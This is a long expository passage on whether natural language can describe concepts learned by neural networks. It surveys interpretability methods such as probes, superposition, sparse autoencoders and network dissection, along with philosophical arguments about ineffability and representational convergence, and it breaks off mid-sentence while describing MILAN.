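# Can natural language express the concepts that neural networks learn?

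## What a learned concept is and what it means to put one into words

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. A network learns from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers called weights. Nobody decides in advance what the weights should stand for, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. They usually report their findings in ordinary words, saying for example that one part of the network responds to curves and another to legal language. They disagree about how much of what a network learns can be described this way.

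A well-known example comes from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, including about a hundred kinds of dog. One small part of it produces a high number when a photograph shows a dog's head, whichever way the head faces. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) labelled that part a dog head detector. They had a computer adjust an image until the part responded strongly, and the resulting picture showed what triggered the response, though its geometry was impossible. They also collected the real photographs that produced the highest numbers. Then they traced the network's connections and found that earlier parts detect left-facing and right-facing heads separately, with each pathway suppressing the other, before a later part responds to either.

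The words "dog head" are shorthand for all of that, and they could be wrong. Olah and colleagues gave seven separate arguments that a simpler family of detectors responds to curved lines, but they still could not rule out that something else, in rare cases, also triggers them.

### Units, directions and probes

A network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers called the activation. Each number in the list is a unit, also called a neuron, and the dog head detector is one of these units. A unit "fires" when its number rises above zero.

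A concept may also correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of units: half of this one, plus twice that one, minus a little of a third. The simplest tool for finding a direction is a linear probe. Suppose researchers want to know whether a layer registers stripes. They run striped and plain photographs through the network, record the activations, and fit one weight per unit so that

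score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

comes out positive for striped pictures and negative for plain ones. The x's are the values of the units, the w's are the fitted weights, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. The sum of products is the dot product of w and x, and the list w is the direction for "striped".

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has used directions of this kind to study a network. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes how people supply the striped examples and researchers then check whether the network's "zebra" classification is sensitive to the striped direction. This check is needed because a successful probe shows only that the activation contains information about stripes, not that the network uses it.

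The link between concepts and directions is an assumption, though a good deal of evidence supports it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built a single direction that pushes a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is added to the activation. Hewitt grants that linear probes work well. A direction is still a useful way to identify a concept, but it is risky to assume that the direction has the same meaning at every strength.

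### Why one unit can serve several concepts

InceptionV1 also contains unit 4e:55, which fires on the whiskers and eyes of cats' faces, on cats' furry legs and on the shiny fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that all three share, and no single word describes them all. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A layer of 500 units has room for only 500 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network that gives each concept its own direction can therefore hold more concepts than it has units. The concepts then interfere with one another, so when one is present, others register faintly too. This interference stays low if most concepts are absent most of the time, because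 few are then present together. In one experiment, the network had to represent five properties of its input in two dimensions. It stored only the two most important when the properties were usually present, but stored extra ones and let them overlap when the properties were rare.

Crowding is one reason a unit responds to unrelated situations, and the way networks are trained is another. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with one unit, which is either on or off, and four equally likely situations A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next word. If the unit fires for A alone, the network predicts perfectly in A and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2,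 or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the unit that fires for two unrelated situations, because its loss is lower.

Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations. It expresses each activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where the d's are fixed directions, called features, each f gives the strength of one feature in this particular activation, and b is a constant. Training pulls the sum towards x and penalises large f's, so that most of them end up at zero. Any one activation then becomes a short list of ingredients from a very long menu. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 units into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts prepared in advance, so it can turn up features that nobody has a name for. But the researcher chooses the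 length of the menu (other runs went as high as 131,072), and the resulting inventory reflects that choice as well as the network.

Cammarata, who helped produce the original evidence for superposition, argued in October 2026 that it was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says that the original team misread its best-known circuit, in which a car detector seemed to be spread over unrelated dog units. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a unit) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Others have yet to test that figure.

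Part of the disagreement is over what to count. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each unit adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One unit adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The unit looks muddled if judged only by these unrelated inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. They found a unit contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, accept that some units are polysemantic, but add that whether a given unit qualifies can depend on what one calls a single concept.

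### What "concept" and "express" mean

Not every direction is a concept. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and leaves out irrelevant information. In their example, someone who understands what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds and can pass it on to others. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a concept as a human-understandable description of a pattern that a model has learned. That definition suits a survey of descriptions, but it assumes an answer to this report's question because it rules out any concept that can't be described. A more neutral definition is that a concept is a reusable distinction that a network or a person draws among inputs and uses to do something.

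In the strictest sense, language can express a learned concept only if an existing word fits it. "Dog head" comes close. "Sentiment" is more doubtful. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well, and called it the sentiment neuron. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) concede that this is not a bad label at first glance, but they would add a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that what the unit tracks probably differs systematically from human sentiment.

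A weaker requirement is that the description be short enough to use. InceptionV1 has units that fire when one side of a small patch of the image is full of fine detail and the other side is smooth. English has no everyday word for this, and the units puzzled Olah and colleagues at first. But one sentence is enough to describe them, and a second can explain that they help find the edge of an object when the background is out of focus.

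People might learn some concepts under a new word, through examples and practice, even if no neat definition is available. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim gives the example of the Korean word *jeong*, an affection that grows over time and that a foreigner cannot really understand without learning a lot about Korean culture. Hewitt and colleagues think people should learn machine concepts the same way. They accept that a long description may exist for any concept, but point out that without the word "house", speakers would have to repeat the description every time and could not form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". They also admit that people can have a word for something without understanding it.

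Finally, "express" could mean only that some finite description exists. In that sense the answer is trivially yes, because a network is a finite list of weights with rules of arithmetic, and English has words for numbers. Anyone could specify exactly when any unit fires by reading the weights aloud and explaining how to multiply and add them. For a network with a billion weights, reading one weight per second without a break would take almost 32 years, and the listener would learn almost nothing from the complete description. Hewitt and colleagues make the same point about a network's exact computation, which researchers can already inspect in full but nobody considers enough for understanding.

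So the dispute is about how short, accurate and useful a description can be, and these goals conflict. "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is short and true of that chess program, but Hewitt and colleagues judge it not detailed enough to help anyone control or trust the system. Accurate descriptions quickly get long. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many units a language model must keep active at each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The number was about 286,000 for the largest model in the Gemma 3 family and 14,000 for the smallest. Even if each unit had a perfect two-word label, a full account of a single step in the largest model would be as long as several novels.

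### Three ways to test a description

Researchers can use three tests to tell a good description from one that merely sounds right. A prediction test checks whether someone who reads the description can predict when the unit or feature is active. A reconstruction test is more demanding because the reader must reconstruct the activation itself from the description alone. A common score gives 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. A use test checks whether a person with the explanation does better on new cases. Schut and colleagues include the use test in their definition of a concept, counting something as a concept if passing it on helps another agent solve a task.

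An invented example shows how the tests can give different results. In it, a network screens photographs for unsafe bridges, and one of its layers has just one unit. The unit's value is 0 when there is no bridge, 2 for a sound bridge and 8 for a cracked one. A researcher describes the unit as "photographs of bridges". The test set holds 100 photographs without a bridge, 50 of sound bridges and 50 of cracked ones.

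The description gets all 200 photographs right on the prediction test, because the unit is active for exactly the photographs with bridges. It does worse on reconstruction. A reader who knows only that there is a bridge can do no better than guess 5, the average value for bridges, which is off by 3 every time. That guess scores about 0.58 over the whole set and 0 on the bridge photographs alone. The description fails the use test because it leaves out the cracks, which are what matter here. Someone relying on it to predict which new bridges the network will flag as unsafe would do no better than chance.

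That result depended largely on the choice of comparison cases. If the test set had contained only bridges, a reader could still have scored 100% by answering "active" every time, and the score would have shown little about the description. The same caution applies to the report by Tigges and colleagues that a language model given a description can tell with 95% accuracy whether a unit fires in a passage, because the comparison is with random text, which makes the test easier. Feldhus and Kopf raise another concern, that when a language model acts as the reader, a high score may depend as much on that model's own skill at spotting patterns as on the description.

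An explanation can also pass the reconstruction test without being useful. "The unit's value is 8" passes, but it teaches the reader nothing about bridges. An explanation with mistakes, meanwhile, may still be useful. AIhub reports an experiment from Kim's group in which people played a cooking game with machine advice of varying quality. Faulty advice still helped when it came with a goal ("chop tomatoes for the pasta sauce"), and during training it helped as much as faultless advice. The experiment tested instructions in a game, not descriptions of units, but it is a reason to judge accuracy and usefulness separately.

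### What people represent and what machines represent

Much of the debate draws on a picture that Kim presented in a 2022 talk. It has two overlapping circles, H for what people represent and M for what machines represent. The overlap holds the concepts that both have, H minus M those that only people have, and M minus H those that only machines have. Kim's standard example of the last region is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators found the move very strange, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. Schut and colleagues complain that interpretability research has mostly tried to fit M into the overlap by looking only for concepts that people already have.

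The circles are a simplification. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts that seem to lie in the overlap would differ on careful inspection, though they assume, without trying to prove, that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently. H also varies from person to person. A grandmaster may be just able to understand a pattern that means nothing to a casual chess player, which is one reason Schut and colleagues took AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters.

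Kim aims to enlarge the overlap by developing a language that people and machines share. According to AIhub, Kim expects that this language would probably not resemble any human language, and that different kinds of task would need different languages. This prediction is about M minus H as a whole, and it doesn't follow from the definition of that region, which includes any concept people lack, however easy or hard it would be to teach them. A sentence was enough to explain the units that compare fine detail with smoothness, which Olah and colleagues had not anticipated, but nobody has yet found a sentence that explains move 37.

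## Arguments about whether some concepts lie beyond language

Philosophers argued about the limits of language long before neural networks existed. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, asks whether there are truths that humans are in principle unable to represent in thought or language. Nobody has settled the question, and the older arguments about it concern people, foreign cultures and imagined aliens. These arguments are still relevant to machines, but each depends on a particular sense of "express". For instance, an argument may show that a finite description exists but leave open whether anyone could use it.

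### Experiences and skills

The oldest of these arguments appeals to experiences that people struggle to put into words. In *Language models and the ineffable*, Trott quotes the psychologist William James, who wrote in 1902 that people who have had a mystical experience say no words can adequately describe it. James concluded that nobody can pass such a state on to others, who must experience it themselves. Trott's other examples include physical pain and human faces. Most people see faces every day but struggle to describe one without comparing it to a face the listener already knows.

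The argument assumes that there is something to know about an experience beyond its causes and effects, and that only having the experience supplies this knowledge. The best reply is that many of the examples are easier to put into words than they seem. The Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, name smells as consistently as they name what they see. Smell seems beyond words in English because English speakers agree much less on names for smells than on names for what they see. Words can also partly describe pain. The McGill Pain Questionnaire asks patients to choose among words such as "throbbing", "pulsing" and "beating", and the groups of words they choose give some reliable information about the cause.

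These words convey which pain someone has, though perhaps not what it is like to have it. To express a concept, in the sense of a reusable distinction, words mostly need to identify it rather than convey an experience. The argument from experience therefore gives little reason to think that a curve detector contains something that could be known only by being one.

Trott also points out that any test of a text-only language model has to be in words, so it can't test for something that words can't express. This limits what researchers can learn by questioning a model, but they can also read its activations, and may find that a unit separates two groups of inputs before anyone can say what either group has in common.

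The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, used skills to argue that people know things they can't put into words. For example, people who can ride a bicycle usually can't say how they keep their balance. According to Polanyi, a cyclist watches the road and relies on sensations of leaning and steering without attending to them. People have to attend to a thing to describe it, but Polanyi argued that they can't attend to it in its own right while relying on it in this way. If the cyclist focuses on one sensation, it loses its meaning as part of the whole.

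Polanyi's argument concerns what people can say about their own skills, and someone else may be able to describe a skill that its owner can't. An engineer who has never ridden a bicycle can film one, work out how the handlebars turn as it leans, and write that down. Similarly, researchers can study how a network recognises a dog's head even if the network can't produce a description itself. Polanyi therefore gives no reason to doubt that a description exists, even a short one. But his argument still holds for learning a skill, since nobody learns to ride by reading the engineer's notes. A description can be correct and still fail a test of whether people can use it, and people may have to learn some machine concepts through examples and practice.

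### Katz's claim that every thought has a sentence

Jerrold Katz, an American philosopher of language, defended the strongest form of the opposite view in the 1970s. His principle of effability holds that "each proposition can be expressed by some sentence in any natural language." In *Philosophy and Translatability*, Enos (2022) identifies the linguists Edward Sapir and Roman Jakobson as forerunners of this view. Sapir compared a language to a coordinate system that can specify every point in a space. Jakobson noted that the new literary form of Chukchi, a language of north-east Siberia, rendered "screw" as "rotating nail" and "chalk" as "writing soap".

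A missing word is therefore not a counterexample to Katz's principle. *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* explains that speakers who lack a word can coin one and define it with words they already have. The principle doesn't require the definition to be short.

Katz held that a proposition is the meaning of a sentence, and that such meanings are built from basic components. "Chase", for instance, breaks down into a physical activity, fast movement, and following something in order to catch it. The crucial premise is that the components humans have, which Katz took to be inborn, are enough to build every possible thought. Enos finds the support for this premise surprisingly weak. Katz observed that speakers almost always find a sentence for what they think, attributed the exceptions to the speaker, and argued that any weaker principle would be arbitrary without evidence of a limit.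 Katz also admitted to having only a sketch of why the components should cover every thought.

Edward Keenan, a linguist at UCLA, asked how anyone could know, when someone can't put a thought into words, that the speaker is at fault and not the language. He gave the example of papers that his readers had started and never finished. Keenan also pointed to artificial languages, which have provable gaps. Propositional logic, which deals only with connectives such as "and", "or" and "not", can't capture why "all dogs bark, Rex is a dog, so Rex barks" is a valid argument. English might also have gaps that its speakers would find hard to notice.

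A further, mathematical objection is that there are more facts than sentences. Every sentence is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle list all the sentences. No such list can hold all the real numbers, and for each real number it is a fact that some other number is larger. Katz replied that the principle covers propositions, not facts. Enos notes the odd consequence that some facts about numbers would then be unthinkable. Even if the objection holds in general, it doesn't apply to neural networks on ordinary computers. These store every weight and activation with a limited number of digits, and a long enough sentence can state any such number.

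The more serious difficulty is that the principle would establish little even if it were true. Katz separated what a language contains from what its speakers can manage, so a sentence counts even if it is too long or tangled for anyone to follow. He even thought that creatures cleverer than humans could use English to express propositions humans can't grasp. A concept that only machines could grasp could satisfy the principle in the same way. Katz's claim thus concerns the weakest sense of "express", that some finite description exists, and this is trivially true for a network. Enos adds that Katz's appeal to a natural fit between human thought and human language can't support a principle meant to cover thinkers of every kind.

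### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that the Hopi language contains a view of the world so foreign that Hopi and English cannot "be calibrated". In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Davidson (1974) asks whether we can make sense of a set of concepts that we could never translate into our own. He remarks that Whorf nevertheless used English to convey what sample Hopi sentences meant.

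Davidson rejects two reasons for calling aliens' noises a language when nobody can translate any of them. The first is that the aliens organise the world differently. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, so anyone who understands this reason must be able to pick out the things the aliens arrange, and therefore shares concepts for those things with the aliens. The second is that the aliens' theories fit the evidence. Davidson replies that fitting all possible evidence just means being true.

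Davidson thinks we cannot make sense of a language that is largely true but untranslatable, because nobody understands truth in a foreign language apart from translation. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" translates the German. Davidson draws on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required any satisfactory theory of truth for a language to yield a statement of this form for each of its sentences.

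Davidson questions whether a chain of translators could get round this. In his example, English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but no English speaker can translate Plutonian. He asks how anyone on Earth would know that the Saturnians were translating and not doing something else. The same doubt arises whenever one AI system reports what another's activations mean.

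Davidson's argument rules out talk of a wholly alien scheme, but it allows one language to have a predicate that nothing in another language matches, provided the two share enough to make the gap intelligible. If someone points at a ketch and calls it a yawl (both are two-masted sailing boats), a companion uses everything else they agree on to judge whether the speaker has misread the rigging or uses the word differently. AlphaGo's move 37 is an example of such a local gap. Commentators could see that the move was strange only because they shared with AlphaGo a board, a set of rules and a standard for winning. Davidson's argument leaves room for machine-only concepts of this kind, but it doesn't guarantee that they can be described briefly.

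Hernández Iglesias, in *Esquemas y rudimentos*, objects to the general principle that no two languages can be mutually untranslatable, because it conflicts with explanations of how people learn languages and how languages evolve. The objection has force even for those who are not relativists, since a two-year-old speaks a language of sorts, and most of what adults say has no equivalent in it. Davidson's argument also fits networks poorly for a more basic reason. It is about speech, meaning sentences that a speaker holds true, but an activation is not a sentence and nobody asserts it. A unit could therefore track something untranslatable without raising the question of whether it belongs to a language.

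### Do different learners settle on the same concepts?

Katz supposed that all humans share a stock of basic meanings. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a bolder idea that also covers machines, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. He proposes that the physical world allows compact summaries that are good for prediction, that a wide variety of learners will settle on roughly the same summaries, and that these correspond to the concepts people use. If he is right, a network's concepts should mostly be ones that people have or could easily acquire.

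Stakenborg, in *An Ontology of Representations*, sets out the conditions that Wentworth uses to make this precise. Take a box of gas in equilibrium, and let X₁ and X₂ be the states of two regions far apart. A summary Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions. The first is that, given Λ, the regions are approximately independent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) ≈ P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second condition is that either region alone is enough to recover Λ, at least approximately. Temperature plausibly meets both conditions. You can measure it with a thermometer in either region, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about one region from further details of the other. Wentworth's central theorem is that summaries meeting both conditions translate between learners with different models of the same data. Stakenborg accepts the theorem, so the dispute is over whether the summaries that matter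 in the real world usually meet its conditions.

Wentworth and a colleague, David Lorell, apply the hypothesis to words in a dialogue called *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*. They distinguish a word from the concept it points to. The concept of a dog is mostly not linguistic, since it includes images and expectations about how dogs behave, but the word "dog" still picks it out. Many concepts have no name yet, but people could give them one. Wentworth conjectures that all natural concepts belong to a few types, and that nouns, verbs, adjectives and short phrases already cover those types. In fluid mechanics, for example, an eddy is a recognisable object, so a noun suits it. If researchers found a structure natural to flowing liquids that suited no part of speech or short phrase, this version of the hypothesis would be false.

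The two discuss how it could fail. Human minds may lack some types of concept, or people may use some types in private that they can't point to with words. Wentworth doubts both, arguing that evolution should have equipped people with any type useful for modelling the world, and that people have put a lot of effort into talking about what is in their heads.

The evolutionary argument is weakest in the areas where AI matters most. Evolution favoured whatever helped human ancestors in their surroundings, and they did not need to predict how proteins fold. Wentworth concedes that large changes in the environment, including AI, could make new types of concept natural. Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that people could name any natural concept. They might still be unable to describe it briefly in existing words.

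In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a related proposal based on measurements. They surveyed evidence that different networks represent data in increasingly similar ways, and found that this holds even between image models and language models as they get larger. They suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality. According to a summary by the blogger mbottoni (2024), they think this happens because a model that must do many tasks needs representations that serve them all, larger models are better able to find such representations, and networks tend to learn simple solutions.

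The comparison uses the distances between inputs in each model. Suppose one model places "dog" and "wolf" 1 unit apart and "car" 6 units from each, while in another model these distances are 2 and 12. The models' activations may look nothing alike, but both place "dog" near "wolf" and far from "car". A simple way to score this agreement is to count how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models.

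Agreement between two models on the distances between activations is limited evidence about their concepts, because rotating all the activations in a layer preserves every distance but can change the value of every unit. Two models could therefore agree perfectly on distances while no unit in one matched any unit in the other. Class notes from the Bau Lab contrast this kind of convergence with work on "rosetta neurons", units in different models that respond to the same pattern. Matching units would make it easier to reuse a description of one network on another. Neither kind of agreement shows that people share the concept.

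### Shared reality or shared data

Stakenborg accepts that today's models converge, but attributes this to their training data. Image models learn from photographs that people chose to take, with cameras designed to suit human eyes, and language models learn from what people chose to write down. If both learn a concept of a car, it is probably because people photograph cars and write about them. The models would then be converging on a human-scale, human-made picture of the world, and a model trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics might learn concepts that have no counterpart in that picture.

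Defenders of convergence can answer that the problem is narrow data, and that a model trained on everything would find the world's real structure. Stakenborg replies that people would still have collected all of that data, using instruments designed around their own theories. Stakenborg also argues that physics itself may not have one best set of concepts. Even temperature corresponds to different things at the microscopic level in a gas of molecules and in a gas of photons, and the entropy of a gas depends on how finely the physicist chooses to divide up its possible states. This second argument is less convincing when applied to learners, which might all settle on temperature because it is useful, whatever its microscopic basis.

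Later work supports part of each position. Envisioning's *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes a December 2025 study in which Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. The better models represented data in similar ways when it resembled their training data. On data far from that, most produced representations that carried little information. Human habits of photography and writing can't easily explain why models of molecules agree. But this agreement was roughly limited to familiar data, which counts against the idea that the models had found the structure of reality.

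Convergence is also not automatic. In a comment under Stakenborg's post, a reader described training the same network design on two corpora. The network reached 97% training accuracy on a corpus small enough to memorise, but its concepts did not carry over to anything else. When the corpus was too large to memorise, it reached only 42.75% but could then sort novels it had never seen into coherent groups.

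The cause of convergence matters more than convergence itself in judging whether language can express models' concepts. If models resemble one another because they learn from people, their concepts should be unusually easy to put into words, but only while they keep learning from people. This reasoning doesn't apply to a program that learns a game by playing against itself.

### Why having the word may not be enough

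Even a model that learns from human data can learn things that people don't know. Training a network to predict what a camera will record next rewards it for using any fact that improves its predictions, including facts that people couldn't have taught it directly because they didn't know the right answers. A network that predicts better than people will therefore probably use facts that people don't understand. Alignment researchers call the problem of extracting such facts from a model "eliciting latent knowledge".

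That argument shows that people currently lack some of the network's concepts, but they might still understand one after a sentence of explanation. The conclusion that some concepts lie beyond language requires the further premise that predictors divide up the world less like people do as they improve. Some alignment researchers expect this. The natural abstraction hypothesis implies the opposite, and no argument from first principles has settled which view is right.

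A separate difficulty is that a concept can be hard to find in a network even when a word for it exists. Suppose researchers want to find the concept "tree" and have 1,000 photographs that people have labelled. Ten of those labelled "tree" show plastic trees good enough to fool the labellers. A direction for "people would call this a tree" matches all 1,000 labels, while a direction for "this is a tree" matches only 990. A linear probe fitted to the labels will therefore favour the first direction, although the researchers want the second. Telling a language model "I mean an actual tree" doesn't guarantee that it will use the right concept, because the model has to interpret those words too, and may have learned only how people use them. Similarly, someone with a computer simulation of every molecule in a forest would understand the question "is that a tree?" but would still have to work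 out which molecules make up a tree.

One hopeful reply is that real and plastic trees behave differently, so a network that has to predict which ones shed their leaves may well have a concept of an actual tree. A botanist who relabels the fakes can help a probe find that concept. This works only where somebody can check the answer. Where nobody can, the obstacle is a lack of evidence rather than vocabulary, since English can state the difference between being a tree and looking like one.

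### Language games and the demand for rules

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024; published in English in 2026) questions whether it makes sense to ask for the rule behind a network's classifications. The argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined someone pointing to a pencil and saying "tove". The word might mean pencil, wood, round, hard or one. W. V. O. Quine later told a similar story about a linguist who hears "gavagai" when a rabbit is in view and can't tell whether it refers to the rabbit, its ears or something else. An image classifier can face the same difficulty. One that had seen wolves only in snowy photographs learned to identify them by the snow.

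For Wittgenstein, people learn what a word means through "language games", the shared activities in which they use it, as when one worker shows another the tools and materials they need. A list of rules can't replace these activities, because someone has to interpret each rule before applying it, and if the interpretation is another rule, that one needs interpreting too. Demichelis argues that engineers trained deep learning networks on examples because they couldn't write down rules for recognising a cat, so there was never a rule for anyone to ask for afterwards. Demichelis concludes that people can have partial interpretations of a network, but never a complete and unambiguous explanation.

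Demichelis recalls a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a map as large as the empire it depicts, which later generations find useless. This is a sound warning against expecting a complete description of a network, since any description has to leave things out. But Demichelis also holds that it makes no sense to ask why a particular neuron gives a particular result. Olah and colleagues asked that about a neuron that detects dog heads, and answered it by tracing the connections from the detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads.

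The lack of a rule also doesn't show that a concept lies beyond words. People can't state a rule that covers every cat, yet they use the word "cat" successfully. The wolf classifier likewise learned from examples rather than from a rule, but "it detects snow" is a short description of its mistake that would help a person predict which photographs it will get wrong.

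## Image networks: units that match a word and patterns people do not notice

Once somebody has thought of snow, it is easy to write that a unit detects snow. But one layer of an image network can have hundreds of units, and studying photographs for each of them takes a long time. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this work in *Network Dissection*. They gathered labelled photographs that show, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of 1,197 concepts appears, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each unit, their program searched for the concept whose labelled areas best matched the places where the unit was most active.

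### Scoring a match between a unit and a word

The image networks in this work compute a unit's value at many positions in a photograph, so each unit produces a rough map of where it responds. Bau and colleagues kept only the top 0.5% of a unit's values over the whole collection. They then compared the area that remained with the area marked for each concept, using a score called intersection over union, or IoU:

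IoU = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in at least one of the areas

The score is 1 if the areas coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose the collection has 100,000 pixels, so the unit's area is 500 pixels. Lamps cover 700 pixels, and 200 pixels belong to both areas. Together the areas cover 500 + 700 − 200 = 1,000 pixels, so the IoU is 200 / 1,000 = 0.2. The program repeats this for every concept and gives the unit the highest-scoring label if its score is above 0.04.

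That threshold has to be very low because the unit's area is always small, which limits the score for anything common. If cars cover 8,000 pixels, a unit whose whole area lies on cars scores only 500 ÷ 8,000, or about 0.06. With 300 of its 500 pixels on cars, it scores 300 ÷ 8,200, or 0.037, and gets no label. A low IoU therefore doesn't always mean that the word describes the unit poorly. If lamps cover 700 pixels, a unit with just 50 of its 500 pixels on lamps scores 50 ÷ 1,150, or 0.043, and counts as a lamp detector.

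Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) later found a real example in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They examined a network that had learned to recognise kinds of place, such as airfields and kitchens, without any labels for objects. One unit scored only 0.09 for "airplane". But on photographs the network had never seen, that unit alone distinguished aeroplanes from other things with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

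The number of units that match a word depends on the network and on what counts as a match. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted the units that matched an object among the 256 in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012. After training on places, 81 units (about 32%) matched an object, with 40 different labels among them. After training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by object, only 49 did, and the most common label was "dog". ImageNet has many breeds of dog to tell apart, so this result is expected if networks learn the distinctions that their task rewards.

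Those counts leave out units that match a texture, a part or a scene. People also recognised more than the program did. In a version of AlexNet trained on places, for 194 of the 256 units (76%), human raters agreed with a short phrase that another person had written. For those 194 units, raters accepted the program's label 71% of the time and the human phrase 91%. The gap was much wider in the first layer, where they accepted the program's label 37% of the time and the human phrase 82%. Bau and colleagues attributed this to the program's word list, which had too few words for the simple colours and textures that the first layer detects.

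Bau and colleagues tested whether, with so many labels available, almost any combination of units would match one. They replaced the 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them, made by rotating the original activations so that no information was lost. The number of different concepts with a match fell by 80%. In this network, at least, words fit single units much better than they fit random mixtures.

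A label could also match a unit that the network barely uses. The 2020 study checked this by switching units off. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the 20 most important units, it fell to 53.5%, which is close to guessing, though accuracy over all 365 kinds of place hardly changed. Units important for many kinds of place tended to match their labels best.

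### Why a missing label proves little

A unit's label is the concept on the list that it matches best, so a low score for that match rules out only the concepts on the list. The unit may not respond to anything consistent. It may also respond to something with a common English name that nobody added, something that takes a whole sentence to describe, or a pattern that people can't see. The score is low in all four cases, but the unit lacks a concept only in the first. Testing more concepts can reveal a name for an unlabelled unit, but it can't rule out every possible name. Bau and colleagues warned in 2017 that a unit would score badly if it matched an understandable concept that was missing from their collection.

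A short list can also produce a match that is too narrow. In another network trained on places, the single best label for unit 106 was "bullring". In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) let their program join labels with AND, OR and NOT. The program's formula for this unit included baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and several other places, but excluded football fields. The unit detects sports grounds in general, and the IoU rose from 0.05 with the single label to 0.17 with a ten-label formula.

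In the lamp example, suppose that 150 of the unit's other pixels lie on candles, which cover 200 pixels in total. "Lamp OR candle" then shares 350 pixels with the unit, and the two areas together cover 500 + 900 − 350 = 1,050 pixels, so the IoU rises from 0.2 to 0.33. Across the 512 units that Mu and Andreas studied, formulas of up to ten labels raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Part of that rise is automatic, because a program that may use more labels can keep the shorter formula if the longer one is no better.

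Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 of the units by hand. They judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some things that were unrelated to each other. In 28 of the 88 meaningful units, the words in the formula didn't seem related, but the pictures did. For example, the formula for one unit that detected vertical rails was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The list had no label for vertical rails, so the program approximated the concept with the labels it had, and a person had to identify it from the pictures.

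Even the formulas left a lot unexplained. Mu and Andreas suggested that the remainder could come from noise, mistakes by the units, or concepts missing from the list. The search could also be a cause. Checking every formula would take far too long, so the program kept only the ten most promising at each step and built on those. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that this shortcut can miss the best formula, and estimates that an exhaustive search in the original setting would take about 280 trillion operations.

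The 31% figure also does not measure each unit's effect on the output, so some of these units may still have a single function, like the "John" unit in a language model.

Easily described units are not always associated with accurate predictions. In the image network, predictions tended to be more accurate when well-described units were active, but Mu and Andreas found the opposite in a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. In that network, simple formulas fitted units that had learned shallow rules, such as treating the word "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction.

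### From lists to free descriptions

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a program that writes a short caption for each unit instead of relying on a list. People first described about 20,000 units from seven networks. For each unit, three people saw the 15 images that activated it most, with the relevant areas highlighted. MILAN learned from these descriptions and then captioned units in networks it hadn't seen.

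The most probable caption is often a bland one, so MILAN chooses the description d with the highest value of

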